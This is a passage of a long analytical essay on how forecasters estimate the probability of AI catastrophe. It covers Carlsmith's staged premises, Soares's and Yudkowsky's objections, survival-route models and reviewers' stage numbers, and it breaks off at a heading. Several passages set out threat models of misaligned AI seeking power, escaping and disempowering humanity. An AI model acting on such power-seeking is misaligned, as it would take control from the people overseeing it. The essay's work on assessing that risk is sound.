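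If the missing routes account for a share f of the total risk, the total is the product divided by (1 − f). Even if f were one half, Carlsmith's estimate would only double, from 5% to 10%. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies a share of roughly 17% to 29%. Soares has to dispute the numbers assigned to the premises to get from 5% to anything like 77%, and most of his comments do.

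Soares also tried the six-premise version, quickly and off the cuff. He gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The three-premise version is broader, so in principle some of the eight-point gap between his totals could be futures that only the broader version includes. But he put Incentives at 100%, and if strong incentives are certain, Alignment Difficulty has to get the same number in both versions. He gave it 95% in one and 90% in the other. So at least part of the gap comes from answering the same question twice, differently. (Soares himself attributed it to the effect of splitting an argument into more stages.)

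A single stage can also leave out routes. Power-Seeking is the claim that *some* deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, so it is true if even one developer deploys such a system. Suppose there are 20 developers, each with a 5% chance of doing so. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they all use the same training method, and it works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance is 5%. A forecaster who writes down 5% after picturing one typical developer has left out the other 19, while writing down 64% assumes that the failures are independent.

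### Does survival need everything to go right?

People who play strategy board games often think in terms of win conditions, which are positions from which they feel confident of winning. For AI, a win condition might be a world in which governments and companies reliably keep anyone from deploying a system that could take over. Avoiding a takeover this year is much easier than reaching such a position, so someone who asks only how a takeover might happen can easily become too optimistic. (A good long-term future also has to avoid misuse and nuclear war, however, so the chance of missing it is not an estimate of the risk of AI takeover.)

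Soares made the related complaint that Carlsmith's breakdown puts the burden on the wrong side, because catastrophe requires all six premises to be true while survival requires only one to be false. The EA Forum wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires every condition on a list, so it can't be more probable than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. The entry adds that both models are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if conditions C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true.

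The labels don't affect the arithmetic. "All six premises are true" is the exact denial of "at least one premise is false", so a conjunctive 5% for catastrophe is a disjunctive 95% for its absence. Carlsmith had already restated his argument with the premises turned round in this way. He wanted to counter the feeling that it is more virtuous to be sceptical, and therefore to give low probabilities to whatever claims one is shown. Soares answered that this was no help, because survival was still the side with many ways to succeed. He wanted Carlsmith to compare the conjunctive case for catastrophe with a conjunctive case for survival, and he sketched one. To be alive in 2070, humanity needs

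- at least 20 years to prepare,
- a fairly easy alignment problem, and
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is good at it.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers and that he only wanted to show how such an argument feels.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that it depends on whether humanity needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

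This objection affects what the 22.5% means. If the three conditions are *necessary* for survival, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%. If they are *sufficient*, it is at least 22.5%. If they are neither, 22.5% is still the probability that all three hold, but by itself it places no limit on the chance of survival. The full calculation needs two more numbers, the chance of survival when all three conditions hold and the chance when they don't. If those are 90% and 20%, say, then survival has probability

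0.225 × 0.90 + 0.775 × 0.20 = 36%.

Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, are jointly sufficient for a catastrophe, which is why their product is a true lower bound.

A person can consistently hold both a 5% conjunctive case for catastrophe and a 22.5% conjunctive case for survival if both figures are lower bounds. Together they cover 27.5% of the possibilities, so the risk could be anywhere from 5% to 77.5%. Soares's challenge is therefore a good one, because answering it requires the forecaster to explain what happens in the other 72.5%, but it doesn't show that most of those futures end badly.

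Carlsmith thinks some arguments really are more conjunctive than others. A prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery, should be broken into its parts. Whether a prediction of AI catastrophe is similarly conjunctive depends on the facts about AI, and we can't settle it by choosing to write the case for catastrophe or the case against it as a list.

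Soares gave his own list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, posted as So8res). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting misalignment but not misuse. His list has more than a dozen things that must go right, in three groups. First, there has to be some way of using AGI to stop the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out without government interference. Second, researchers have to see every lethal technical problem far enough ahead to solve it. Third, the organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without splitting up or leaking the technology.

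He doesn't claim that every item is strictly necessary. Very good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination, and humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to run human brains on computers first. He also raises the objection that the items are correlated and accepts it. He thinks humanity's general competence links them, and he has a low opinion of that competence after the US government's handling of COVID. He says his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about competence, however many problems he lists.

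This last claim is a little too strong. Say there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. A competent humanity gets each of 12 things right with probability 90%, and an incompetent one with probability 20%. Multiplying the overall chance of each item, 27%, gives survival odds of about one in seven million. Allowing for the common cause gives

0.10 × 0.90¹² + 0.90 × 0.20¹² = 2.8%.

That is much higher, as Soares says it should be, but it is still below 10%, and a longer list would lower it further. The 10% is a minimum only if a competent humanity would be sure to get everything right.

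The survival list can leave out routes too. In the comments, a reader called titotal objected that So8res treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Humanity could also survive because an AI system tries to take over and fails, but the list omits this route. If there is a 97% chance that something on the list goes wrong but only an 80% chance that a misaligned system then wins, the risk is about 78% instead of 97%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human reasoning is poor compared with what is possible. He argued that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that a program that taught itself Go in about three days surpassed 2,500 years of human play. These are reasons to give the premise a high probability, but titotal's point was that it should be on the list, where readers can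 see how much the risk estimate depends on it.

Calling a case disjunctive doesn't show that the routes are likely or distinct, either. Ten routes to disaster at 0.1% each can't add up to more than 1%. As the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, probabilities can be added only when the events are mutually exclusive, and people rarely do the sum. They just say that "the case for X is disjunctive", which hides any overestimate. The post acknowledges that many disjunctive arguments are sound. The obvious worry in Soares's case is double counting. He lists incompetent governments, a careless research culture and a leaky organisation separately, but if one underlying failing produces all three, they mostly happen in the same futures.

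### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues avoid double counting by taking their four survival routes in order: technical plateau (the scientific barrier), cultural plateau (the ban), alignment, and oversight. They compare the routes to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if the holes line up.

The routes can overlap. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, in which case both plateaus would occur. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island to which two companies may each send a boat. If both boats arrive, it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. The chance of rescue depends on how likely the second company is to send a boat when the first doesn't.

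The next table shows this risk calculation for an imaginary "alignment fan", one of several characters used to illustrate the range of results.

| Route | Chance of success if earlier routes failed | Share of all futures saved at this step | Futures not yet saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 18% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 36% | 36% |
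| Oversight | 40% | 14.4% | 21.6% |

The chance of doom is 21.6%. Adding the four chances of success directly would have given a 120% chance of survival.

A strong optimist who gives each route to survival a 90% chance gets a 0.01% chance of doom, while a pessimist who gives each route 10% gets 66%. The paper says the optimist considers *survival* 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of doom. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by less than a factor of three. The paper also misstates the range for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each route between 5% and 25%. It reports a risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower end should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

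These slips don't affect the main conclusion that it is hard to get the risk below 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us still has to give alignment and oversight at least a 75% chance of success between them to bring the risk down to 5%, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think their objections to each route make such confidence unreasonable.

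The calculation assumes that the four routes cover every way of surviving. The paper considers some odd ways, such as divine intervention, astonishing luck, or a stalemate between rival misaligned AI systems, and mostly treats them as special cases of alignment or oversight. It leaves readers to add an entry for "other survival stories" if they want one.

Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, questions whether the stalemate counts as oversight. Suppose there are many superhuman systems, most of them misaligned, and none can take over because the others would stop it. It is strange to count this as oversight, since humans aren't detecting or disabling anything, and the paper's arguments against oversight don't clearly apply to it. Dung compares it to the fact that no single person has destroyed humanity. Individuals aren't powerful enough, and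 large groups that want everyone else dead find it hard to organise.

Broadening the definition of oversight to include the stalemate would make the list logically complete, but it wouldn't correct the number. If a forecaster gave oversight 40% without thinking of a stalemate, that figure still leaves it out. A catch-all entry has a similar weakness, according to Dung, because nobody can estimate the chance of a collection of scenarios with no idea what is in it.

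His own proposal is to estimate the risk twice, once from a list of routes to survival and once from a list of routes to catastrophe. Missing routes make the first estimate too high and the second too low, so he recommends treating them as upper and lower bounds on the true figure. Comparing the two also tests their coherence, because if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

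The test works only if both lists are about the same outcome, and the published lists aren't. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. They also don't count as doom a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people considerable personal freedom, and some of Carlsmith's catastrophes may be like that. His 5% is therefore not a lower bound on the probability of doom as they define it. The method also deals only with missing routes. If Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment ought to be 10%, his product is too high even though his list is incomplete.

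In a published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that their figure is an upper bound and were happy to add stalemates and similar outcomes as a fifth route. But they doubted they had overestimated by much. They compared their method to working out whether a friend will come to your party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but they thought it would be rather bizarre if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

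The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people know the usual reasons for missing a party from seeing hundreds of parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside superhuman AI. The first published commentary to look for a missing route also found one that Cappelen and colleagues thought worth adding.

If a fifth route has a 20% chance of working when the other four have failed, adding it lowers the alignment fan's risk by a fifth, from 21.6% to 17.3%. Adding a missing route to a list of catastrophes can change the total by a larger proportion, because the total is usually small to begin with. If Carlsmith's list misses a route that has a 5% chance in the futures where his premises don't all hold, including it raises his total from 5% to nearly 10%.

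### Outcomes that overlap

The outcome may also include several overlapping endpoints. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three permanent ones: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. They define an existential outcome as one or more of these, and warn that the endpoints overlap and share causes. The overall risk therefore can't be found by adding the three risks, nor the chance of avoiding all three endpoints by multiplying the chances of avoiding each.

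They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. If extinction has a probability of 2%, permanent collapse 3% and permanent disempowerment 5%, adding them gives a total risk of 10%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) gives a 90.3% chance of avoiding all three, which leaves a risk of 9.7%. But extinction also ends civilisation and human influence. If the 2% is already included in both of the other figures, and they don't otherwise overlap, the risk of at least one endpoint is 3% + 5% − 2% = 6%.

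Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total in a way that can't double count. They ask whether a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe, C, happens. Writing E for an existential outcome, they get

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers futures in which humanity reaches a permanent endpoint without any such catastrophe. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are better at making them, until nobody can realistically take the decisions back. They might be healthy and rich throughout. Dropping the term assumes that its probability is zero.

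One of Carlsmith's six premises, Power-Seeking, has this problem because it requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith told Soares that basically any catastrophe story implies such damage. That is plausible for a violent takeover but much less so for a slow and prosperous loss of control, in which damage may be hard to identify until control is gone. Some of those futures are outside his subject because people hand power to the AI systems. Where the systems do seek power, by making themselves ever harder to replace, he would need to count the loss of control itself as damage or accept that his premises leave the case out.

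Because C either happens or doesn't, the two terms never overlap, even when the same causes contribute to both. The causes themselves can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competitive pressure, and note that competition can weaken safeguards and misuse can involve autonomous systems. They don't combine the four into a probability because they have no calibrated way to measure each one or to model how they interact. Their equation is true whatever numbers go into it, so a forecaster can use it to identify which numbers are needed but must get their values elsewhere.

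It also shows why a single factor can mislead on its own. Suppose C has a 10% chance and 30% of such catastrophes are unrecoverable, so the risk from this branch is 3%. A new safeguard then prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the unrecoverable ones, leaving a 2% chance of each. P(E | C) has risen from 30% to 50%, even though the risk from the branch has fallen from 3% to 2%.

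## Is multiplying many stages a fallacy?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By early 2016 Trump had got through four of them. On Silver's numbers, Trump's chance should then have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination.

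In 2016, Yudkowsky used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate a mistake he says he has often seen. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, puts a probability on each, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks three things usually go wrong.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won his way through to March. People who know the rule can still make this mistake, because merely supposing that Trump has won four stages changes their view of him much less than watching it happen would.

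People also overlook that there is sometimes more than one way to reach a stage, so the listed steps don't all have to happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Finally, people prefer probabilities near the middle. Matching the markets' 74% for the last two stages requires numbers like 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Without a market, those numbers would sound overconfident, especially to anyone who has read that things people call 90% likely happen less than nine times in ten. A long enough list of stages can therefore push the probability of anything towards zero, even if the reader supplies the numbers, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to make the list longer. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to.

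### How much does the Trump case show?

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A forecaster who had said 10% would have given the actual result about six times the probability Silver did, so the nomination is real evidence that 2% was too low. But a pundit who had guessed 2% without listing any stages would have done just as badly. Yudkowsky also picked the example after it had gone wrong, and he regrets that it was too late to disagree in advance. He doesn't count the staged forecasts in which the unlikely outcome didn't happen.

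The comparison between 25% and 74% is more useful because it tests a conditional number and doesn't depend on who eventually won. It still isn't a clean test, because Silver's 25% was an average over all the ways Trump might have got through four stages, from scraping through to winning easily, and market traders had seen which of these happened. Even if 25% was the right average, Trump's chance could be 74% in up to a third of those cases, since a third of 74% is about 25%. So the gap is a mild surprise for someone who believed Silver's numbers.

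Silver's error at each stage need not have been large. If he had averaged 68% per stage instead of 50%, his total would have been 10%, and few people would have mocked that afterwards.

### Shading numbers toward the middle

Suppose the right conditional probability for every stage is 95%, but a cautious forecaster writes 85%. With six stages, the product should be 74%, but the forecaster gets 38%. With ten, it should be 60%, but the forecaster gets 20%. Each extra stage lowers the forecaster's product by about another tenth relative to the correct one, so an error that looks like modesty at any one stage can make the total much too low.

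But shading toward the middle raises any number that starts below the middle. The forecaster who turns 95% into 85% has moved it two-ninths of the way to 50%. Here is what the same habit does to six stages with other starting points:

| Right number for each stage | Number the forecaster writes | Right product | Forecaster's product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 85% | 74% | 38% |
| 80% | 73% | 26% | 16% |
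| 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 0.006% | 0.04% |

Shading therefore makes a product too low only if most of the stages really are likely. Carlsmith's premises are a mix of likely and unlikely ones. If he shaded his numbers this way, undoing it would raise his two 65%s to 69%, his 80% to 89%, and his 95% to at most 100%, and lower both 40%s to 37%. The product would rise from 5.1% to 5.9%, so a general reluctance to write extreme numbers can't have made his 5% far too low.

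### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's other example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman put numbers on about 30 things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky calls this "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and says it commits the first two errors at length and invites the third. He doesn't say which of Kaufman's numbers are wrong.

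Several commenters objected to this. One thought Kaufman's reply showed that he hadn't made the mistakes, and another complained of criticism by insinuation. A third defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Kaufman's numbers give only about a 3% chance that everything goes well through storage, so if it does, something surprising must explain it. For example, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry. Someone would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival too, and most of Kaufman's later chances of failure should fall. Adjusting 30 numbers for every such explanation would be daunting, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed it.

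Kaufman pointed out that he had since made a second model. In it, he dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed. He also removed most of the probability he had set aside for "other" failures, because long discussion with readers had made him more confident that the list was complete. Dropping the near-certain steps is a good defence against shading. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, their joint probability is 90%. Someone who shades each one to 95% gets 60%, while someone who leaves them all out gets 100%, which is much closer to 90%.

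The word "fallacy" also drew complaints. It could mean that splitting an event into stages is itself an error, or that people who do so often make certain errors. The multiplication itself is valid, because the chain rule is a theorem. If the result is wrong, either an input is wrong or the product is the probability of something narrower than its author says. One commenter worried that the name lets people dismiss any staged estimate without identifying which number is wrong.

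Carlsmith accepted that the charge raised real questions about his report, and he added the version with three premises partly to address them. But he continued to split claims, because it can be hard to see how many separate things a claim requires when it is left whole. "A rogue AI will escape and take over the world" sounds like one event, but it requires a system that wants power, a failure to notice this, an escape, and the defeat of everyone who tries to stop it. People sometimes rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, and writing out the parts is the obvious remedy. Yudkowsky is well aware of this danger, and his earlier name for the multiple-stage fallacy was the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

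A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages all the time and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is only one person's memory. Those forecasters were also working on questions that mostly resolved within about a year, so they could check how often events they had rated 90% likely happened. Nobody has had that kind of practice in forecasting the end of human control.

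Multiplying many stages can just as easily make a risk estimate too high. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 5% chance, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A forecaster who overestimates each route at 20% gets 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. Avoiding the disaster requires avoiding all ten routes, so the forecaster has multiplied ten stages and put each at 80% instead of 95%. Anyone who cites the multiple-stage fallacy against a low estimate of AI risk should be equally suspicious of a high estimate based on a long list of things humanity must get right to survive.

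### Ten stages to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered a much longer chain in the contest that gave Bates a prize. (Sanders is the commenter who later questioned Bates's simulation.) Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The contest's judges had put that chance at between about 10% and 45%. The paper forecast the arrival of the technology rather than a catastrophe, but if the technology is unlikely to arrive by 2043, an early catastrophe is also less likely.

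| What has to happen by 2043 | Credence, given the stages above | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
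| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection themselves, writing that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds" and that a good sceptic must ask whether theirs is fair. They consider two of Yudkowsky's three errors and declare themselves "innocent of both sins". On alternatives, they say they worded the stages so generally that almost any kind of AI would have to pass through them. On conditioning, they give examples of probabilities that it changed. They expect people in a world on course for this kind of AI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also expect more regulation, because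 people will fear for their jobs, and a higher risk of war, because a country like Russia might lash out if it saw that its economic and military power was about to become worthless.

They don't mention middling numbers in their defence, but they hardly need to. If they shaded all ten numbers by the rule above, undoing the shading would lower the 16% to 6% and the total to about 0.2%. But they calculated the 16% from estimates of computing needs and hardware progress, so perhaps it should stay as it is. Correcting only the other nine numbers would give a total of 0.6%.

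Conditioning is a harder problem for them. The largest unknown behind the 16% is how much computing power this kind of AI needs. They start from an estimate for the human brain and give an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 of it. If the AI does cost less than $25 an hour, the most likely reason is that it needs relatively little computing power, and then the world also needs fewer chips. They say themselves that manufacturing would be easy at the low end of the range and nearly impossible at the high end. They raised the probability for chips and electricity for this reason, but 46% still looks low for a world that has already passed the stage they thought least likely. Even so, changing it to 80% would only bring the total to 0.7%, so a critic who wants to get to 10% has to find faults in several places.

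AI progress since 2023 provides some evidence about these stages. In August 2026 Liam Robins revised the staged estimate of AI risk he had published the year before, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He cites a massive improvement in AI agents over the previous year and revolutionary AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. These advances are strong evidence on the algorithms stage, where 60% now looks too low. They are less direct evidence on the learning stage, because a computer can check a proof or a program immediately, while many jobs give slower feedback.

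Other events of 2026 are evidence in the opposite direction. Robins notes that in June the US government temporarily restricted access to two of the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models, and that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for government intervention to pace progress. Neither event makes the 70% for avoiding regulation look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that pressure for regulation would grow as the technology came closer, so their conditioning has held up well in this respect. They also expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the next 20 years, so rapid progress alone doesn't refute them.

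Setting both software stages to 100% and leaving the other stages unchanged raises the total from 0.4% to 1.7%. Setting the cost stage to 100% as well raises it to about 10%. But leaving the other stages unchanged repeats the mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to Silver. The 60% for robots was conditional on passing the earlier stages at some time before 2043, perhaps as late as 2042. If the software is ready in the 2020s, engineers have well over a decade to build the robots, lower the costs and recover from a war or a recession, so the later numbers should rise too. Passing a stage early is more informative than merely passing it, just as the way Trump won was more informative to the markets than the fact that he won.

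### Five stages or two?

A more recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares whose title states its thesis about superintelligent AI. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and arrived at 2.6% for the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. For that to happen, he thinks, five things have to go wrong:

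- people build superintelligent agents (90%);
- ordinary training fails to align them (30%);
- more sophisticated methods fail too (30%);
- people don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40%);
- the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

He says that each number is conditional on the ones before, and he answers the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy in advance. He accepts that people can make almost anything look improbable with enough stages and some false modesty, and that Silver arguably did so. But he thinks his own case is different, because Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, whereas better methods still seem quite likely to align AI if ordinary training fails.

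Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Soares works, argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate suffers from all three of Yudkowsky's problems. Before publishing, he paraphrased the five stages and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the paraphrase was accurate, so the two are disagreeing about the same claims.

Harms's best evidence concerns conditioning. Bentham's Bulldog argues that sophisticated methods will work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (training by reward). But that stage matters only if ordinary training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, has already failed, so Bentham's Bulldog counts the same reason for optimism twice. Harms suggests merging the two stages and asking whether alignment of either sort has a 91% chance of success, as the separate 70% estimates imply (1 −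 0.3 × 0.3). Merging them doesn't change the total, but it makes people decide whether they believe the 91%, which is harder to defend as a modest guess than two separate estimates of 70%.

The complaint about missing alternatives is weaker. Harms mentions deliberate misuse, a single power-hungry AI among many well-behaved ones, and a gradual process in which competition pushes humans aside. Bentham's Bulldog had counted other uses of AI separately, at about 8%, and did not intend his 2.6% to cover them. The single power-hungry AI and the gradual process are better objections, since both could happen even if most AI systems turn out well.

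The argument about middling numbers concerns one remark in Bentham's Bulldog's review. He admits that many people he respects put the risk much higher than he does, but replies that if we take "the outside view" on each step (judging it by general considerations such as expert disagreement, without a detailed model), many of the steps are quite uncertain and the total still comes out near his own. Harms answers with an absurd example. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. Somebody who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable outside-view estimate of the chance of surviving that year. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance of doom. Even 99% is too low here because there are so many stages.

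Harms is right about this, and Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers show why. Suppose he gives 10% credence to the view of a pessimist who puts all five stages at 90%. The pessimist's total is 59%, so the overall risk should be

0.9 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 59% = 8.2%.

If he instead blends the two views at each step, his numbers become 90%, 36%, 36%, 45% and 81%, and the product is 4.3%. As with Aida and Bjorn, the pessimist deserves more of his trust once the early stages have turned out as the pessimist expected. He makes the related point that even a small credence in someone else's high estimate raises one's own, but he doesn't apply it to the product.

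A footnote in the review describes someone who finds the subject too hard and puts 50% on each of the five steps, which gives about 3%. Harms would prefer two stages: whether people build such an AI and, if they do, whether it is fine. The same person would then get 25%, though nothing about AI has changed. Someone who picks 50% out of ignorance has to pick it for a particular question, and if they apply it to every stage, the number of stages determines the result.

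Harms also makes the kind of argument he criticises. To dispute the claim that a near miss has a 60% chance of saving us, he lists five things that would have to happen: the AI is frightening, people notice, they band together, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes his opponent's remark that five stages at 80% multiply to only about one in three, and concludes that 60% is far too confident. But if an AI has frightened people enough for them to unite and defeat it, the chance that they then ban the technology is probably well above 80%.

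### What belongs to the method

Multiplying many stages can still give a high probability. Robins's estimate has eleven stages and comes to 42%, an average of 92% per stage, because he thinks several of the usual reasons for optimism were never plausible. He then gives 60% of the weight to a much lower forecast by people with strong forecasting records, which lowers his estimate to the 17.42% in his title. A year earlier, his stages multiplied to 37.5%. He thought that was far too high and cut it to 3.38% with a series of discounts, which he now considers a mistake. With those discounts, his new total would be only about 4%, so most of the rise from 3.38% came from changing how he adjusts the product.

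Using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones are needed, or shading estimates toward the middle, is an error in applying the method, and a critic can correct these numbers one at a time. Leaving out alternative routes is partly a labelling error, since the product is still a correct probability for the listed route. But the method itself requires more numbers than a direct estimate does, many of them about strange hypothetical worlds. If people consistently misjudge such worlds in the same direction, each further stage adds to the error.

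By the chain rule, the total should be the same however finely someone divides the argument, so one can check for this error by comparing a short version with a long one. Going from three premises to six changed Carlsmith's and Soares's totals by only about a tenth each, in opposite directions. Both knew about the alleged fallacy and could see both versions, so they may have been unusually careful. But the number of premises explains almost none of the difference between their estimates.

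## Do people's stage numbers fit together when they are tested?

To test whether a person's stage numbers are coherent, we need a second estimate of the same outcome from that person. Open Philanthropy collected both when it asked outside reviewers for their own numbers on Carlsmith's six premises, and then for their overall probability of a catastrophe in which all six are true. By the chain rule, the overall probability should equal the product of the six numbers.

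Most of the answers are public in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the earliest from 2021. Most reviewers filled in the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, but Soares wrote free-form comments. Nine of the twelve reviewers in the published summary put a number on every premise: the philosophers David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel and Neel Nanda, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, an anonymous software engineer, and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The table gives their answers in percent and adds the product of each reviewer's answers.

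| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
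| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |

Eight of the nine totals are within a percentage point of the product of the stage numbers. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it appears, because at least three of the eight reviewers got their total by multiplying, and a total calculated that way will match the stages whatever the reviewer believes about the overall probability. Lifland wrote out the multiplication as his answer, Garfinkel wrote that his answers "imply" 0.4%, and Aschenbrenner listed the three numbers he had changed from Carlsmith's and worked out the consequence.

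Garfinkel later commented on the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he was a little surprised his estimate came out as low as 0.4%. He would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, which is about five times as high. He could close that gap by raising Alignment Difficulty alone from 15% to about 74%, but that would abandon his main disagreement with Carlsmith. He thought the long chain of conditions might have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument really does have many conditions.

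Kokotajlo explained in the same discussion that his real view was more pessimistic than his six numbers implied, for reasons to do with the multiple-stage fallacy. His first three numbers multiply to 52%, so the product of all six would stay below 65% even if he raised the last three to 100%. If the 65% covers only futures in which all six premises hold, as the form specified, at least one of the first three is too low by his own judgment. But the published summary describes the column as the overall probability of doom by 2070, so some of his 65% may cover catastrophes in which not all six premises hold.

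The two reviewers known to have compared the product of their stage numbers with a separate judgement both found the product lower, as Yudkowsky would predict. But two reviewers are a very small sample, and a reviewer whose two figures agreed had no reason to post a comment about it.

Thorstad's total attracted the most ridicule in the comments, and one reader reported guffawing at it. Another pointed out that extreme credences aren't wrong in principle, since anyone who spreads belief over millions of distinct possibilities must give most of them tiny numbers. A further comment suggested being more hesitant about very low stage numbers than about very high ones. Putting a stage at 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, which nobody would call overconfident, but putting one at 0.1% limits the whole product to at most 0.1%. None of this makes Thorstad incoherent, so any error in his numbers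 would be an error about AI.

### Numbers that multiply correctly but describe different things

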